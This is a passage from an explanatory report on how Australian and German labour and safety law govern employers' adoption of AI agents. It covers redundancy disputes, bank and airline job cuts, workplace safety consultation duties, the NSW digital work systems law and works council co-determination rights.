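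LVL80 lost the defence. Commissioner Sarah McKinnon found that the company had effectively made its decision before consulting the administrator, who had "no meaningful opportunity to contribute to the decision-making process". Without proper consultation, the redundancy was not genuine. McKinnon also found that the company could have moved him into a vacant job as a sales and operations administrator.

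If the defence fails, the Commission must still examine whether the employer acted harshly, unjustly or unreasonably before it can find the dismissal unfair. McKinnon found this dismissal unreasonable because the administrator had no warning and the company never seriously discussed the other vacancy with him. The Commission awarded him just under $18,000, with $12,000 paid to him directly and the rest to his superannuation (retirement savings).

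That is roughly six weeks' salary. A company that expects software to save it $155,000 every year might tolerate that expense, although legal costs and publicity could add to it. Awards can be higher. In another 2026 case, a cybersecurity worker won $56,000 from the financial technology firm Prospa, which had failed to consult properly, according to Information Age's *Cybersecurity worker wins $56k over flawed redundancy* (2026). But an employer can avoid this expense by consulting properly and looking for other vacancies for the worker, and can still replace them with AI.

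The administrator had also argued that AI could not fully do his job, because negotiating contracts takes commercial judgement. He said the company had simply shared his duties among other employees. McKinnon agreed that some of the administrator's work had gone to colleagues, but said this is common in redundancies and does not necessarily make a dismissal unlawful. The outcome therefore depended on the short meeting and the vacant job, not on whether AI could draft or negotiate a crane contract.

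An AI system's performance could matter under section 389 in one way. If people still have to do the work that an employer says its software has taken over, the employer may still need the job. The Commonwealth Bank conceded something close to this when it said that the 45 roles "were not redundant". Evidence that calls were rising was directly relevant to whether the bank still needed people to answer them.

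However, the test is only whether the employer needs the job, regardless of how well the software performs. If LVL80 had been content to let AI produce worse contracts, it could still have abolished the job. A system's poor performance helps a dismissed employee only when it leaves enough work for somebody else to do.

### The 2026 cuts at NAB

National Australia Bank (NAB) gave its employees much less to check. On 20 October 2026 it announced plans to cut up to 2,500 roles by mid-2027, including up to 1,500 before the end of 2026. It cited "rapid technological change", a harder economy and stronger competition. *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the cuts would affect about six percent of NAB's staff, and that the union said NAB had told it around 180 roles would move to Vietnam and India.

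Employees learned of the plan from an email sent at the same time as the notice to the stock exchange. The email did not name departments or roles. When managers met the union that morning, they did not say which jobs would go or whether AI was the cause, according to The New Daily's *How NAB workers found out about layoffs* (2026). Eleven days earlier, the bank's head of technology and AI, Pete Steel, had told a parliamentary inquiry that NAB had not yet lost any full-time-equivalent employees to AI, but that some jobs would go eventually.

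NAB had duties to consult and had apparently promised to do more. The Finance Sector Union's *NAB restructures and job cuts*, an update on a smaller restructure, says the bank's enterprise agreement requires it to consult on changes, discuss their effects, consider feedback and reduce the harm. The union's *NAB’s WFH changes delayed, AI consultation, underpayments* had also reported that NAB had committed to consult staff before making final decisions on its strategy for offshoring and AI. An email giving the number of jobs to go looks hard to reconcile with that promise, unless the bank regarded "up to 2,500" as a proposal still open to change.

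In the talks that followed, NAB extended consultation to 11 November and put off forced redundancies until 27 January 2027. It also agreed to improve retraining, count January pay rises in redundancy payments, and provide detailed assessments of the proposed changes. The source for these concessions is *Workers force NAB back-off* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper that closely follows the union's account. NAB still intended to cut 2,500 positions.

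The detailed assessments could be valuable if they show which tasks the bank expects AI to take over. Employees could then compare the plan with the work they do, as the Commonwealth Bank's call centre staff did, which isn't possible with a phrase like "rapid technological change". The Commonwealth Bank had named a particular system and effect, which made its mistake easy to expose, and other employers may have learned to be vaguer. A duty to give written reasons, like the one in the newer model term, makes it harder to be vague, but the union's summary of the NAB agreement doesn't list one.

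On 23 November, after the extended consultation had closed, more than 400 NAB employees learned from automated emails that the bank had accepted their requests for voluntary redundancy. Their managers had not yet spoken to them. The bank apologised. According to Information Age's *NAB apologises after email error reveals layoffs early* (2026), the union said NAB had blamed a mistakenly entered retrenchment date. The union itself blamed the speed of the restructure. No dispute over the NAB cuts appears to have reached the Commission by early December.

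### Qantas and the move to an outside supplier

Qantas announced a deal on 10 November 2026 that would affect about 850 corporate jobs, roughly three percent of its Australian workforce. The consulting firm Accenture would take over some of the airline's back-office services and do most of the work in India. Automation and AI would change those services further over time. Xinhua's *Qantas says 850 jobs to be affected by outsourcing deal* (2026) reported that the airline would consult employees and their unions "before determining individual outcomes" and that it expected the first changes to be in place by mid-2027.

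That promise leaves important matters open, such as who moves to another job, who retrains and who leaves. But Qantas had already chosen Accenture and decided that most of the work would go overseas. The Australian Services Union said the airline had assured it in August that there was no plan to offshore jobs, and it wanted to know what had changed (Information Age, *Qantas to axe 850 jobs in AI overhaul*, 2026). The union demanded that Qantas honour the assurance (Australian Aviation, *‘Keep your word’*, 2026).

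The two sides also disagreed about AI's role in the decision. Chief executive Vanessa Hudson told staff that the scale and speed of change were "unprecedented" and that standing still was not an option. The New Daily's *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs* (2026) reported that the union accused the airline of using AI as an excuse to send work abroad. The terms of the deal partly support the union's claim, since the work moves to India first and AI transforms it later. As with NAB, there was no sign by early December that the dispute had gone to the Commission.

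The order of events also affects who could oversee any AI agents introduced later. Suppose that in 2028 Accenture uses an agent to approve Qantas's supplier invoices. The Australian finance staff who knew which suppliers tend to send duplicate bills may have left by then, and most of the people correcting the agent's mistakes would work for Accenture in India. Any duty to consult them would depend on Indian law and on Accenture. The remaining Qantas employees could invoke their own consultation term only if Qantas made a major change that significantly affected them. Their best time to ask about future AI is during the current talks, while Qantas still employs the people who understand the work.

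## Australian safety law: consultation on risk and the power to stop work

In the disputes at the Commonwealth Bank and LVL80, employees had a legal argument because people stood to lose their jobs. Work health and safety law obliges employers to consult workers about risks to their health, including their psychological health, even when every job is secure. An employer could therefore have to consult staff who are overloaded by correcting an AI agent's mistakes, even where the duty in awards and enterprise agreements would not apply.

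The rules come from the model Work Health and Safety Act. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body for workplace safety, created it in 2011. A model law has no force until a parliament enacts it. Every state and territory except Victoria has done so, with local changes, and so has the federal parliament for the workplaces it regulates. Victoria has its own statute. Employers there must also consult before making decisions that may affect health and safety, according to OHS Reps' *Digital Work Systems Tool*, a guide from the state's union movement.

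The model Act covers more people than awards and agreements do. Its definition of "worker" includes contractors, labour-hire staff and senior managers, so the executive who runs a bank's call centre has the same right to be consulted as the people answering the phones.

### Consultation while the plan is still open

Section 47 requires a business to consult, so far as is reasonably practicable, workers who are, or are likely to be, directly affected by a health or safety matter. Section 48 requires the business to share relevant information, give workers a reasonable opportunity to express their views and contribute to the decision, take those views into account, and tell them the outcome in good time. If the workers have elected a health and safety representative, the consultation must include that person.

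Under section 49, a business must consult workers when identifying hazards and assessing risks, when deciding how to eliminate or reduce those risks, and when "proposing changes that may affect the health or safety of workers". It must also consult them on certain procedures, such as those for training workers and monitoring workplace conditions.

The word "proposing" makes this duty start earlier than the standard duty to consult on major change, which begins only after a definite decision. An employer has to assess the risks of a new system before it can sensibly choose one, and must involve workers in that assessment. Safe Work Australia applied the rule to AI in guidance released on 23 July 2026 (date from Thomsons' *AI at work*). The agency tells businesses to consult workers and their representatives before introducing digital technology that may affect health and safety, so that those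 consulted can help identify the risks and decide how to manage them.

A pilot can therefore trigger the duty. Suppose the wholesaler tries its invoice-paying agent on real invoices for a month, with two clerks checking every payment on top of their usual work. The trial may affect the clerks' health, so the wholesaler should consult them before it begins. If the IT department only runs the agent on last year's invoices and no clerk is involved, the duty probably doesn't apply yet.

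The weakness is that the employer first judges whether a change may affect anyone's health. A finance director who sees the agent as a simple accounting tool may never consider its effect on health. Consultation is also limited to health and safety. The clerks can discuss how many payments one person should have to check, but safety law gives them no right to discuss whether the agent is worth its price.

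### Mt Arthur Coal

A ruling about vaccination shows what can happen when an employer skips this step. In October 2021, BHP's Mt Arthur coal mine in New South Wales announced that workers would need a COVID-19 vaccination to enter the site. The mining union challenged the rule at the Fair Work Commission, where a five-member Full Bench had to decide whether it was a lawful and reasonable direction, which employees must obey.

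In December 2021 the bench found the direction unreasonable because the company had not consulted its employees as sections 47 and 48 required. The company had not given them a reasonable opportunity to contribute to the decision on whether to have a vaccination rule. It had only told them that it was considering one and, after announcing it, discussed how to carry it out. The bench accepted that the direction was lawful on its face and saw a strong case for it on health grounds.

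The same reasoning could help staff who work with an AI agent. If an employer directs its clerks to approve an agent's payments without ever consulting them, and the arrangement puts their health at risk, a clerk disciplined for refusing could argue that the direction was unreasonable. Refusing would still be risky for the clerk, because failure to consult is only one factor in deciding what is reasonable, and a tribunal might see much less danger in approving payments than in a pandemic.

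The argument also depends on the employer directing an employee to do something. An employer that lets the agent pay invoices without human approval may not be directing anyone. After the ruling, the mine could still consult properly and then issue the same direction again.

### Software updates and later reviews

Consultation under safety law also continues after launch, because businesses must consult workers throughout the process of identifying hazards, assessing and controlling risks, and reviewing whether the controls work. According to Safe Work Australia, a business must review its controls before a change "such as a software update" that is likely to bring new or different risks. It must also do so when the controls are not working, when it identifies a new hazard, or when consultation shows a review is necessary. Health and safety representatives can request a review if they reasonably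 believe that one of these things has happened and that the business has not dealt with it adequately.

The right to request a review suits AI agents, whose behaviour can change after a supplier replaces the underlying model. If the new model sends clerks twice as many doubtful invoices, their representative can ask for a review of the workload without having to show that the employer has made a major change. Safe Work Australia's *Example opportunities and risks of AI and digital technologies* (2026) also treats updates as a possible hazard, because frequent updates add to workloads while people relearn the system, and an update may accidentally disable a sensor or alarm.

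Not every change to an agent's settings will require consultation. Raising the agent's payment limit leaves the wholesaler's clerks with fewer payments to approve, so the employer could reasonably conclude that the change doesn't increase the risk to their health. The employer would need to consult if the clerks also had to recover the agent's mistaken payments from angry suppliers, because larger errors could then expose them to more pressure and abuse.

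### Which harms count

Psychosocial hazards are features of work that can cause psychological harm, and Safe Work Australia lists several that an agent could easily create. When software takes over routine tasks, fewer people may be left to handle a more demanding set of cases. Work becomes less stimulating when people spend more of their day reviewing AI output, and they lose control over it if a computer sets the pace. Customers may also abuse staff when the technology works poorly or when the business hasn't told them it is using it.

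The agency's fact sheet adds two hazards that concern human approval. Workers may have little authority to override an automated decision, or may not know how. They may also be responsible, in some cases legally, for decisions they can neither control nor explain. A bank employee who has to approve 400 of an agent's decisions a day, and is blamed for the bad ones, faces both problems. A discussion of that employee's workload would naturally turn to how many decisions one person can properly check and whether the checker may stop the agent. Those are choices about how the agent is configured and monitored, although the law addresses them to protect the employee.

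Agents can also make work safer, so representatives may sometimes want an agent to do more. Safe Work Australia notes that automation can reduce physical and mental demands, and that content filters can spare staff from distressing material.

Harm to customers can be a safety matter. A business must protect the health and safety of other people its work affects, and the fact sheet gives the example of flawed patient care plans created by digital technology. If nurses cannot override such a plan, the danger to patients and the nurses' lack of control are both safety risks.

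Safety law doesn't require employers to consult employees about purely financial harm. If an airline's AI agent underpays a thousand refunds and the customers don't notice, employees who spot the error have no right under that law to be consulted, because nobody's health is at risk. If the customers do notice and spend the next month shouting at call centre staff, the staff have a strong case for consultation. Even then, the airline might reduce the risk to staff by hiring more people or cutting off abusive callers, without changing the agent.

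### The powers of health and safety representatives

Workers can ask a business to arrange the election of a health and safety representative, who acts for a defined work group such as the accounts department. Representatives can do much more than attend meetings, but their stronger powers have stricter conditions.

A representative can ask for information without suspecting a breach. The business must give them access to the information it has about hazards affecting the work group and about the group's health and safety. For the invoice clerks, this could include the agent's error rate and the number of invoices it sends them each day, because both affect their workload. The Act protects workers' personal and medical information but, unlike the model consultation term for enterprise agreements, makes no general exception for commercial secrets. The representative may also ask anyone for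 help, including a software specialist, though the business doesn't have to pay for it.

The supplier of an AI agent may hold the most useful information about its hazards. Safe Work Australia says that designers of AI and digital technologies must tell the businesses using their products what hazards they have identified and what action is needed to control them. A representative could then ask the employer for that information. But the model Act's duties on designers refer to plant, substances and structures. These terms suit machinery better than software, so a developer might dispute that the duties cover an agent.

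The representative can issue a **provisional improvement notice**, which is a written order to fix a breach of the Act. They must reasonably believe that someone is breaching the Act, or has breached it and is likely to do so again. They must also have completed approved training and consulted that person first. The notice identifies the breach and sets a deadline at least eight days away.

Failing to consult is a breach of section 47. A representative who learns that an agent will go live next month can therefore issue a notice requiring the employer to consult the work group, without hiring a lawyer or going to court. The employer has seven days to ask the regulator to send an inspector. If it does, the notice has no effect until the inspector has confirmed, changed or cancelled it. An employer that neither complies nor asks for a review commits an offence. As first drafted, the model Act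 set the maximum fine for a company at $250,000 for this offence and $100,000 for failing to consult.

A representative can direct members of the work group to stop work if the representative has a reasonable concern that the work would expose them to a serious risk to their health or safety, "emanating from an immediate or imminent exposure to a hazard". The training requirement applies here too. The representative must normally consult the employer and try to resolve the problem first, but may act at once if the risk is too serious and immediate to wait. Individual workers also have the right to stop their own work on the same grounds.

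These conditions are easier to meet when a robot starts moving unpredictably than when an agent wears people down over several months. Psychological harm can qualify, and the illness may come later, because only the exposure to the hazard has to be immediate or imminent. A representative might be able to act if a malfunctioning agent was sending violent images to content moderators. A growing backlog of invoices would be much harder to describe as a serious and imminent danger.

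The direction to stop work applies to the workers and does not switch off the agent. If the agent needs a clerk's approval for every payment, payments will stop when the clerks stop work. If it needs no approval, it can keep paying invoices with nobody checking them, which may leave everyone except the clerks worse off. The employer can give the clerks suitable alternative work in the meantime.

When the two sides cannot resolve a safety issue, either can ask the regulator to send an inspector. Safe Work Australia has consulted on whether other states should copy Queensland, which allows a specialist tribunal to settle these disputes. Its discussion paper examines the limits of the present system, "particularly for complex disputes". A disagreement about whether an agent's approval queue is exhausting people would be complex, because the inspector would have to judge the software, the staffing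 levels and the medical evidence together.

### The prohibition notice at a Sydney university

An inspector, unlike a representative, can order the employer itself to stop an activity. This order, called a prohibition notice, requires a serious risk from immediate or imminent exposure to a hazard, which is similar to the test for stopping work. The notice lasts until the inspector is satisfied that the employer has dealt with the risk. An inspector could therefore order a business to stop using an agent, including one that runs without any human approval.

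In September 2025 the state regulator, SafeWork NSW, used this power to issue a prohibition notice that stopped the University of Technology Sydney from announcing planned job cuts, because of the risk of psychological harm to staff. *Recent developments in work health and safety law* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Allens, covered the notice as an example of action over psychosocial risk in a white-collar workplace.

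The notice matters for AI because it shows that a regulator will treat psychological harm as serious and imminent, and will step in before a management decision takes effect. But it did not save the jobs, and the university published its proposals for academic staff later the same month. An employer that had to suspend an agent could also bring it back after adding staff or supporting them better. The notice concerned people who were about to learn that they might lose their jobs, and the slower strain of supervising bad software would be a harder case.

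### The New South Wales Digital Work Systems Act

New South Wales has gone further than the model law. Its Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026, which received assent on 18 February 2026, defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". This definition clearly covers AI agents. It would also cover much older technology, including rostering programs and arguably spreadsheet formulas.

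SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* summarises the Act's three main changes. The Act amends the general safety duty to state that a business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. It adds a specific duty about software that allocates work. It also gives union officials who hold a safety entry permit the power to require help inspecting a system.

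#### Section 21A and the allocation of work

The specific duty is in the new section 21A. A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the allocation of work by a digital work system does not put a worker's health and safety at risk. The bill, NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), lists four risks that the business must consider:

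- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance of workers
- unlawful discrimination in practices or decisions

Legislators probably had delivery apps and warehouse software in mind, but many AI agents also allocate work. The invoice agent does so each time it sends a difficult case to a clerk. If it sends each clerk 300 cases a day, the wholesaler would have to consider whether that workload is excessive. The wholesaler would also have to consider whether tracking how quickly each clerk clears cases is unreasonable surveillance, even if it does so to check that human approval still works.

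The four risks all concern workers, so using an agent that pays the wrong suppliers but gives the clerks a manageable workload would not breach section 21A. The section also contains no duty to consult. Workers would rely on sections 47 to 49 for consultation, and could use the list of risks as an agenda.

#### Union inspections

Union officials with a safety entry permit can already enter a workplace to look into a suspected breach of safety law and inspect any work system relevant to it. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* confirms that this includes digital systems. In practice, the right is of little use if the official cannot access the system. The new power lets the official require the business to give "reasonable assistance to access and inspect" it.

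The official must give at least 48 hours' but no more than 14 days' notice and follow guidelines that SafeWork NSW issues. For an AI agent, reasonable assistance might mean that an administrator logs in, displays the agent's permissions and explains how it selects cases to send to staff. It is less clear whether the business would have to extract six months of logs or ask an overseas supplier to explain the model, so the guidelines will need to cover both.

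The bill extends an existing civil penalty for withholding documents to cover a business that refuses to help without a reasonable excuse. The model Act originally set that penalty at up to $50,000 for a company. Breaching section 21A is more serious because the section belongs with the Act's general safety duties, and breaching those is a criminal offence. The maximum penalty rises if the business exposed someone to a risk of death or serious injury, especially through recklessness or gross negligence.

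#### Business objections

Business groups objected that the definition was too broad and that union officials could gain access to confidential business and customer data. An earlier version of the bill, from 2025, had an even broader definition that also included "software", according to Mondaq's *Use of AI and automation in the workplace to be regulated*. The article called the proposed duty the first of its kind in Australian safety legislation and noted that the state was moving ahead of a national review.

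The definition is as broad as the complaint suggests, but this matters less than it first appears. A business breaches the duty only if its system puts workers at risk, and a union official may inspect a system only if it is relevant to a suspected breach. A harmless spreadsheet meets neither condition. Confidentiality is a more serious worry, because an official inspecting an agent with access to customer accounts may see those accounts as well as the agent's settings. The existing law restricts how permit holders may use and disclose what they find, and a business need not provide help that would break another law. Detailed guidelines could reduce the problem further, for example by letting a business hide customers' names.

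Parliament also made concessions. The bill that the lower house passed had no notice period and did not require public consultation on the guidelines. The final Act requires both, along with a review that must begin after 12 months. The notice period disadvantages workers, because a business could change an agent's settings in the 48 hours before an inspection. An official who wants to know how the agent behaved last month will need its logs as well as its current configuration.

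#### What is in force

When SafeWork NSW described its progress, the only provisions of the Act in force were those that allow the regulator to prepare the guidelines. The rest start on a date announced by the state government, which must be at least one month after the guidelines are published. SafeWork NSW planned two rounds of talks with selected groups, followed by a public consultation of four to six weeks.

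In July 2026, HSF Kramer's *Is AI raising the bar on your WHS obligations* still called the changes "impending". A start date may have been announced since then, so a business or union in December 2026 would need to check before relying on section 21A or the inspection power.

The delay matters most for inspections, because SafeWork NSW describes the change to the general duty as a clarification, and businesses in the state already have to manage the risks of AI and consult workers about them. Since 1 July 2026, businesses in New South Wales have also had to follow the state's codes of practice unless they can show an equal or higher standard of safety, according to IM Action OHS's *WHS Regulatory Updates Australia January 2026* (2026), a safety supplier's blog. This gives the existing duties more weight and makes a code's guidance on psychosocial hazards harder for employers to ignore.

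### The national review of October 2026

A national review could eventually extend some of these ideas to other states. Safe Work Australia spent more than a year examining the model laws in its Best Practice Review. It heard that unions wanted better rights to consultation, representation and participation, while businesses wanted laws that were simple to understand and based on their industry. It also heard calls for more attention to AI and digital work. The ACTU (2026) argued that workers and their representatives should be "active partners in identifying risks, shaping solutions, and holding duty holders to account".

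Safe Work Australia published the review's final report in October. ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026) describes its recommendations for stronger worker representation and consultation rights and for better enforcement. The review also calls for a national strategy on AI and emerging technologies, covering workplace surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and workers' loss of control over their jobs. The ACTU welcomed the report and said unions should be able to take action themselves when a regulator cannot or will not prosecute.

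A strategy would not itself bind employers. Safety ministers would first have to agree on changes to the model Act, and each parliament would then have to adopt them. The subjects in the ACTU's summary closely resemble the risks in section 21A, so such a strategy would still treat AI as a danger to the people who work with it. An agent's errors towards customers would matter only when they affected someone's health.

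Victoria may act sooner on its own. Thomsons reported that in July 2026 the state government proposed laws against intrusive surveillance and unfair uses of AI at work, with controls on automated decisions that affect workers' rights. HSF Kramer thought the package could also expand employers' existing duties to consult.

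## German works councils: where the law gives a veto over AI

Under Australian law, an employer that has properly consulted its staff about an AI agent may introduce it over their objections. In Germany, an employer sometimes needs the works council's agreement, or a ruling that replaces it, before it can act. The rules are in the Betriebsverfassungsgesetz (BetrVG), which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English as the *Works Constitution Act* (2001).

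Employees can elect a works council in any establishment with at least five permanent staff, but a study by IW, an economic institute close to employers, found councils in only seven percent of establishments, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber*. The councils are mainly in large companies, so they still represent about one in three private-sector employees, down from one in two in 1996. The Act excludes senior executives, and public authorities come under separate laws. Zöllner (2024) notes in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* that the federal law for public staff has no clauses on AI, and that some observers want parliament to add them.

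Parliament added three references to AI to the BetrVG in 2021, in the sections on planning, outside experts and selection guidelines. The works council's strongest right over AI agents comes from a much older provision on technical devices that can monitor employees, and that provision does not mention AI.

### Consultation on plans and the right to an expert

Section 90 requires an employer to inform the works council "in due time" of plans for working procedures and operations, "including the use of artificial intelligence", and to supply the necessary documents. The employer must then consult the council on how the plans would affect employees and their work, early enough for the council's objections and suggestions to influence the plans.

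This duty starts earlier than Australia's standard duty to consult on major change, and it does not depend on job losses or retraining. A German wholesaler that wanted an agent to match invoices to orders and pay them would have to consult its works council while still planning the project, even if every invoice clerk kept the same job. *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a checklist for employers from the law firm Covington, places this step before the employer finalises its decisions.

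During the consultation, the council can ask who will correct the agent's mistakes, or propose that a person approve large payments. The employer can reject such a proposal. If the employer fails to inform or consult the council, the council can go to a labour court. Section 121 also allows a fine of up to €10,000 for withholding the information, which is a small amount for a large company.

The council's general right to information under section 80 continues after the agent is launched. The employer must give the council comprehensive information in good time, and the council can ask at any time for documents it needs for its duties. Where necessary, the employer must also make knowledgeable employees available. At the wholesaler, this could mean the engineer who set the agent's permissions.

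Business secrets are less of an obstacle to getting documents in Germany than in Australia, where the model consultation term lets an employer withhold confidential ones. Members of a works council must keep quiet about any business secret that the employer has expressly declared confidential, even after they leave office, so the employer has a weaker excuse for keeping the supplier's test report from them. Companies with more than 100 permanent employees also have a separate finance committee, which discusses matters such as new work methods. But the company can refuse to give this committee documents if disclosure would put business secrets at risk.

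Few works council members can judge a test report without help. A council may call in an outside expert if it needs one for its duties, but employers often dispute the need. Since 2021, section 80(3) has treated an expert as necessary if the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer pays, as Covington's checklist confirms. The two sides must still agree on details such as the choice of expert and the fee, so an unwilling employer can cause some delay. The expert must keep the same secrets as the council. An Australian health and safety representative may also ask a specialist for help, but the employer doesn't have to pay.

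### Negotiation over job cuts and reorganisation

Sections 111 and 112 cover major operational changes that could seriously disadvantage a substantial part of the workforce, in companies that normally have more than 20 employees with voting rights. These changes include large staff cuts, fundamental changes to how the business is organised, and entirely new working methods. Introducing an agent that takes over most of an accounts department's work could qualify.

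The employer must inform the works council and negotiate two agreements with it. The first, the reconciliation of interests, covers whether, when and how the change will happen, but the works council cannot force the employer to sign it. The second, the social plan, compensates employees or softens the effects on them, for example through severance pay or retraining. If they cannot agree on a social plan, a conciliation committee can usually impose one. The council can therefore make replacing people with an agent more expensive, but it cannot prevent the change.

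An employer that skips the negotiations may have to compensate employees for their losses. Covington also lists court orders against the change as a possible consequence but calls them controversial. Dismissals have a clearer safeguard, because under Section 102 any dismissal is void if the employer has not first consulted the works council. The Australian company LVL80 paid an employee about six weeks' salary after consulting him too late, whereas in Germany a dismissal without consulting the works council would not have ended his employment.

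These negotiations often come too late to influence the agent itself. According to ZAAR, a labour law research centre in Munich, a speaker said in a 2024 talk that introducing AI and making a later operational change are usually separate business decisions. The wholesaler might introduce its agent in January, promising that nobody will lose a job, and close the accounts department the following year. By the time the works council can demand a social plan, the agent has been paying invoices for months and the company depends on it.

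### A veto over selection guidelines

Section 95 gives the works council a veto over guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer, regrade or dismiss. In establishments with more than 500 employees, it can also demand that the employer draw up such guidelines. A 2021 amendment clarified that both rights still apply when AI is used to draft the guidelines.

Covington gives the example of a tool that filters employees to decide whom to make redundant. By contrast, it says a general assistant such as Microsoft Copilot, which answers questions, summarises documents and helps with drafting, would not normally trigger the right. The same distinction would exclude the wholesaler's invoice agent.

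For recruitment agents, however, this veto directly covers part of the configuration. If an agent rejects applicants with gaps in their employment history, the works council can veto that criterion. In *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, the law firm CMS advises employers to be ready to explain what data such a system relies on and to address the risk of unlawful discrimination. Section 94 gives the works council a similar veto over general criteria for assessing staff.

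### Technical devices that can monitor employees

Section 87(1) no. 6 contains the right that matters for most agents. It gives the works council co-determination over "the introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor" how employees behave or perform. The words "designed to" suggest that the right covers only equipment an employer buys for surveillance, such as a camera above a production line.

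The Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, has interpreted the clause much more broadly, to cover any device objectively suited to surveillance, whatever the employer intends. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, reports that courts have applied the right to an Outlook calendar, an Excel spreadsheet, a company Facebook page and a Twitter account. A spreadsheet is covered if it shows, for example, who completed which task and when.

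Employers' lawyers dislike this test. CMS's *Labour and employment law 2026* (2026) calls it contrary to the wording of the Act and blames it for significant delays to software updates and AI projects, though it gives no figures. The criticism is fair as a reading of the word "designed", but the court's approach makes more sense given the clause's purpose, which is to protect employees from unjustified intrusions on their personal rights. An employee whose every keystroke is recorded has reason to worry even if the manager has not yet looked at the data.

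Almost any agent that works alongside people would meet the test. The wholesaler's agent would normally record which clerk approved a payment, when, and after how long. Singapore's IMDA recommends measuring how often staff reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because very fast approvals may mean staff aren't reading what they approve. Software that measures this is plainly suited to monitoring performance, so a German employer needs the works council's agreement before using it.

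An agent that produces no information about identifiable employees could fall outside the works council's veto right under no. 6. Suppose an agent reconciles bank statements overnight under a technical account, nobody approves its steps, and its logs contain no staff names. The works council would have no veto over it under that provision, even though its mistakes might be far more dangerous than the invoice agent's. Human approval strengthens the council's legal position because it creates data about the person who approves.

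The right covers the use of a device as well as its introduction. If the wholesaler later wants a weekly report ranking clerks by approval speed, it needs the works council's agreement for the report, even if the agent has been running for a year. An update that adds a similar function raises the same issue. A company therefore cannot avoid co-determination by introducing surveillance in small steps, whereas an Australian employer might avoid the duty to consult on major change that way. Raising the agent's payment limit from €500 to €5,000 is different, because it doesn't change what the employer can learn about the clerks.

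The employer also cannot treat the works council's silence as consent under Section 87, which sets no deadline for objecting. The Act does set a deadline for some personnel decisions. For example, if the works council does not object to a transfer within a week, the employer may treat the transfer as approved.

### Co-determination over health protection

Section 87(1) no. 7 gives the works council a similar right over measures to prevent accidents and illness and to protect health. The right applies where legislation or safety regulations impose a general duty but leave the employer some choice about how to meet it. For example, German employers must assess the mental strain of work, and the works council can help decide how.

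This right could cover decisions about the agent that are unrelated to surveillance. If clerks must approve 400 payments a day, the works council could seek an assessment of the strain and then demand breaks, training or a limit on cases per clerk. Such a limit might lead the employer to slow the agent down or hire more people to check its work. Covington states that the right applies before and during an AI system's operation.

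The council must still connect its demand to employees' health. No. 7 does not help if the agent pays the wrong suppliers but does not harm the clerks' health. Section 91 gives the council a separate right to corrective measures, but this right is harder to use. The changes must obviously contradict established findings on how to design work for people, and they must place a special burden on employees.

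### When the two sides cannot agree

If talks on a matter in section 87 fail, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. The employer and the works council appoint equal numbers of members and try to agree on a neutral chair. If they cannot, a labour court appoints one. The employer pays the chair and any outside members.

The committee first looks for a compromise. If it has to vote, the chair abstains in the first round and votes in a second round if the first produces no majority, so the chair often decides the outcome. The committee must consider the interests of both the business and the employees. Its decision has the same effect as an agreement, but either side can ask a labour court to review whether the committee exceeded its powers.

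A committee could allow the wholesaler's agent but forbid managers from using approval times in appraisals. It could also require the company to delete the names in its logs after 30 days. The works council's veto lasts only until the committee decides, so an employer with a reasonable plan can expect to get its agent eventually. But the employer has to wait for that decision, which gives it a good reason to compromise.

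Large companies can also face disputes over which works council is responsible, since a single site, the company and the whole group may each have one. In January 2025 the regional labour court in Cologne considered this problem in a case about electronic time recording. The court's newsletter, LAG Köln (2025), explains that judges should leave complex technical and unresolved legal questions about responsibility to the conciliation committee. If neither the company council nor the group council obviously lacks responsibility, the court can set up two committees, preferably with the same chair to avoid conflicting decisions. An AI agent used across a group could lead to the same dispute before anyone has discussed what the agent does.

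If an employer goes ahead without agreement, Covington advises that the works council can seek a preliminary injunction to prevent the rollout of an AI system, or to suspend one already in use until the employer has completed the co-determination process. A court may also find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. The injunction is much stronger than an Australian one for failure to consult, because the employer needs the works council's agreement or a committee decision to lift it, not just a few meetings.

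### Surveillance data and the agent's reliability

The works council's veto under no. 6 covers the information an agent produces about employees, which has little to do with how well the agent does its job. CMS's article on AI and IT co-determination recommends that the employer and works council establish what surveillance the system makes possible and then decide what to permit. With Copilot, for example, they might discuss automatic meeting minutes, which show who said what. For recordings of online meetings, many companies have agreed to warn participants in advance and let them object.

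CMS complains that works councils often go beyond this and demand a full data protection review of the software. It also says worries about overwork and job losses complicate the talks. Under CMS's approach, the employer can set rules on how staff should use AI in its own policy, or both sides can choose to put them in a works agreement.

At the wholesaler, the works council could therefore insist on limits to the use of approval records, but it could not use no. 6 to require that a person approve every payment above €1,000. It could still ask for this approval rule in return for signing quickly, since section 88 allows voluntary works agreements on additional matters. An employer keen to launch before the end of the year might accept.

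In this bargain, the works council has the most influence over the agent's configuration when delay would be expensive for the employer. An employer that can wait can refuse the payment limit and go to the conciliation committee, which can impose terms only on matters subject to co-determination. The committee therefore cannot impose the limit unless the works council shows that the limit protects employees' privacy or health.

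The veto could even make an agent harder to oversee. Clerks may reasonably fear that managers will use approval times to identify slow workers, and their works council may refuse to let the company collect this data. The company would then find it harder to detect clerks who approve everything without looking. As a compromise, the company could measure approval times for the whole team and identify individuals only after a serious error. This would protect clerks from routine surveillance and still reveal whether human approval had broken down across the team.

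### The Hamburg decision on ChatGPT

A case in Hamburg showed how an employer can allow AI at work without triggering co-determination. A global medical technology manufacturer wanted its employees to try generative AI and published guidelines on its intranet, but use was voluntary. Employees who wanted to use ChatGPT had to open private accounts and reach it through a web browser, according to the law firm Loschelder (2024). They also had to pay any costs themselves (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024).

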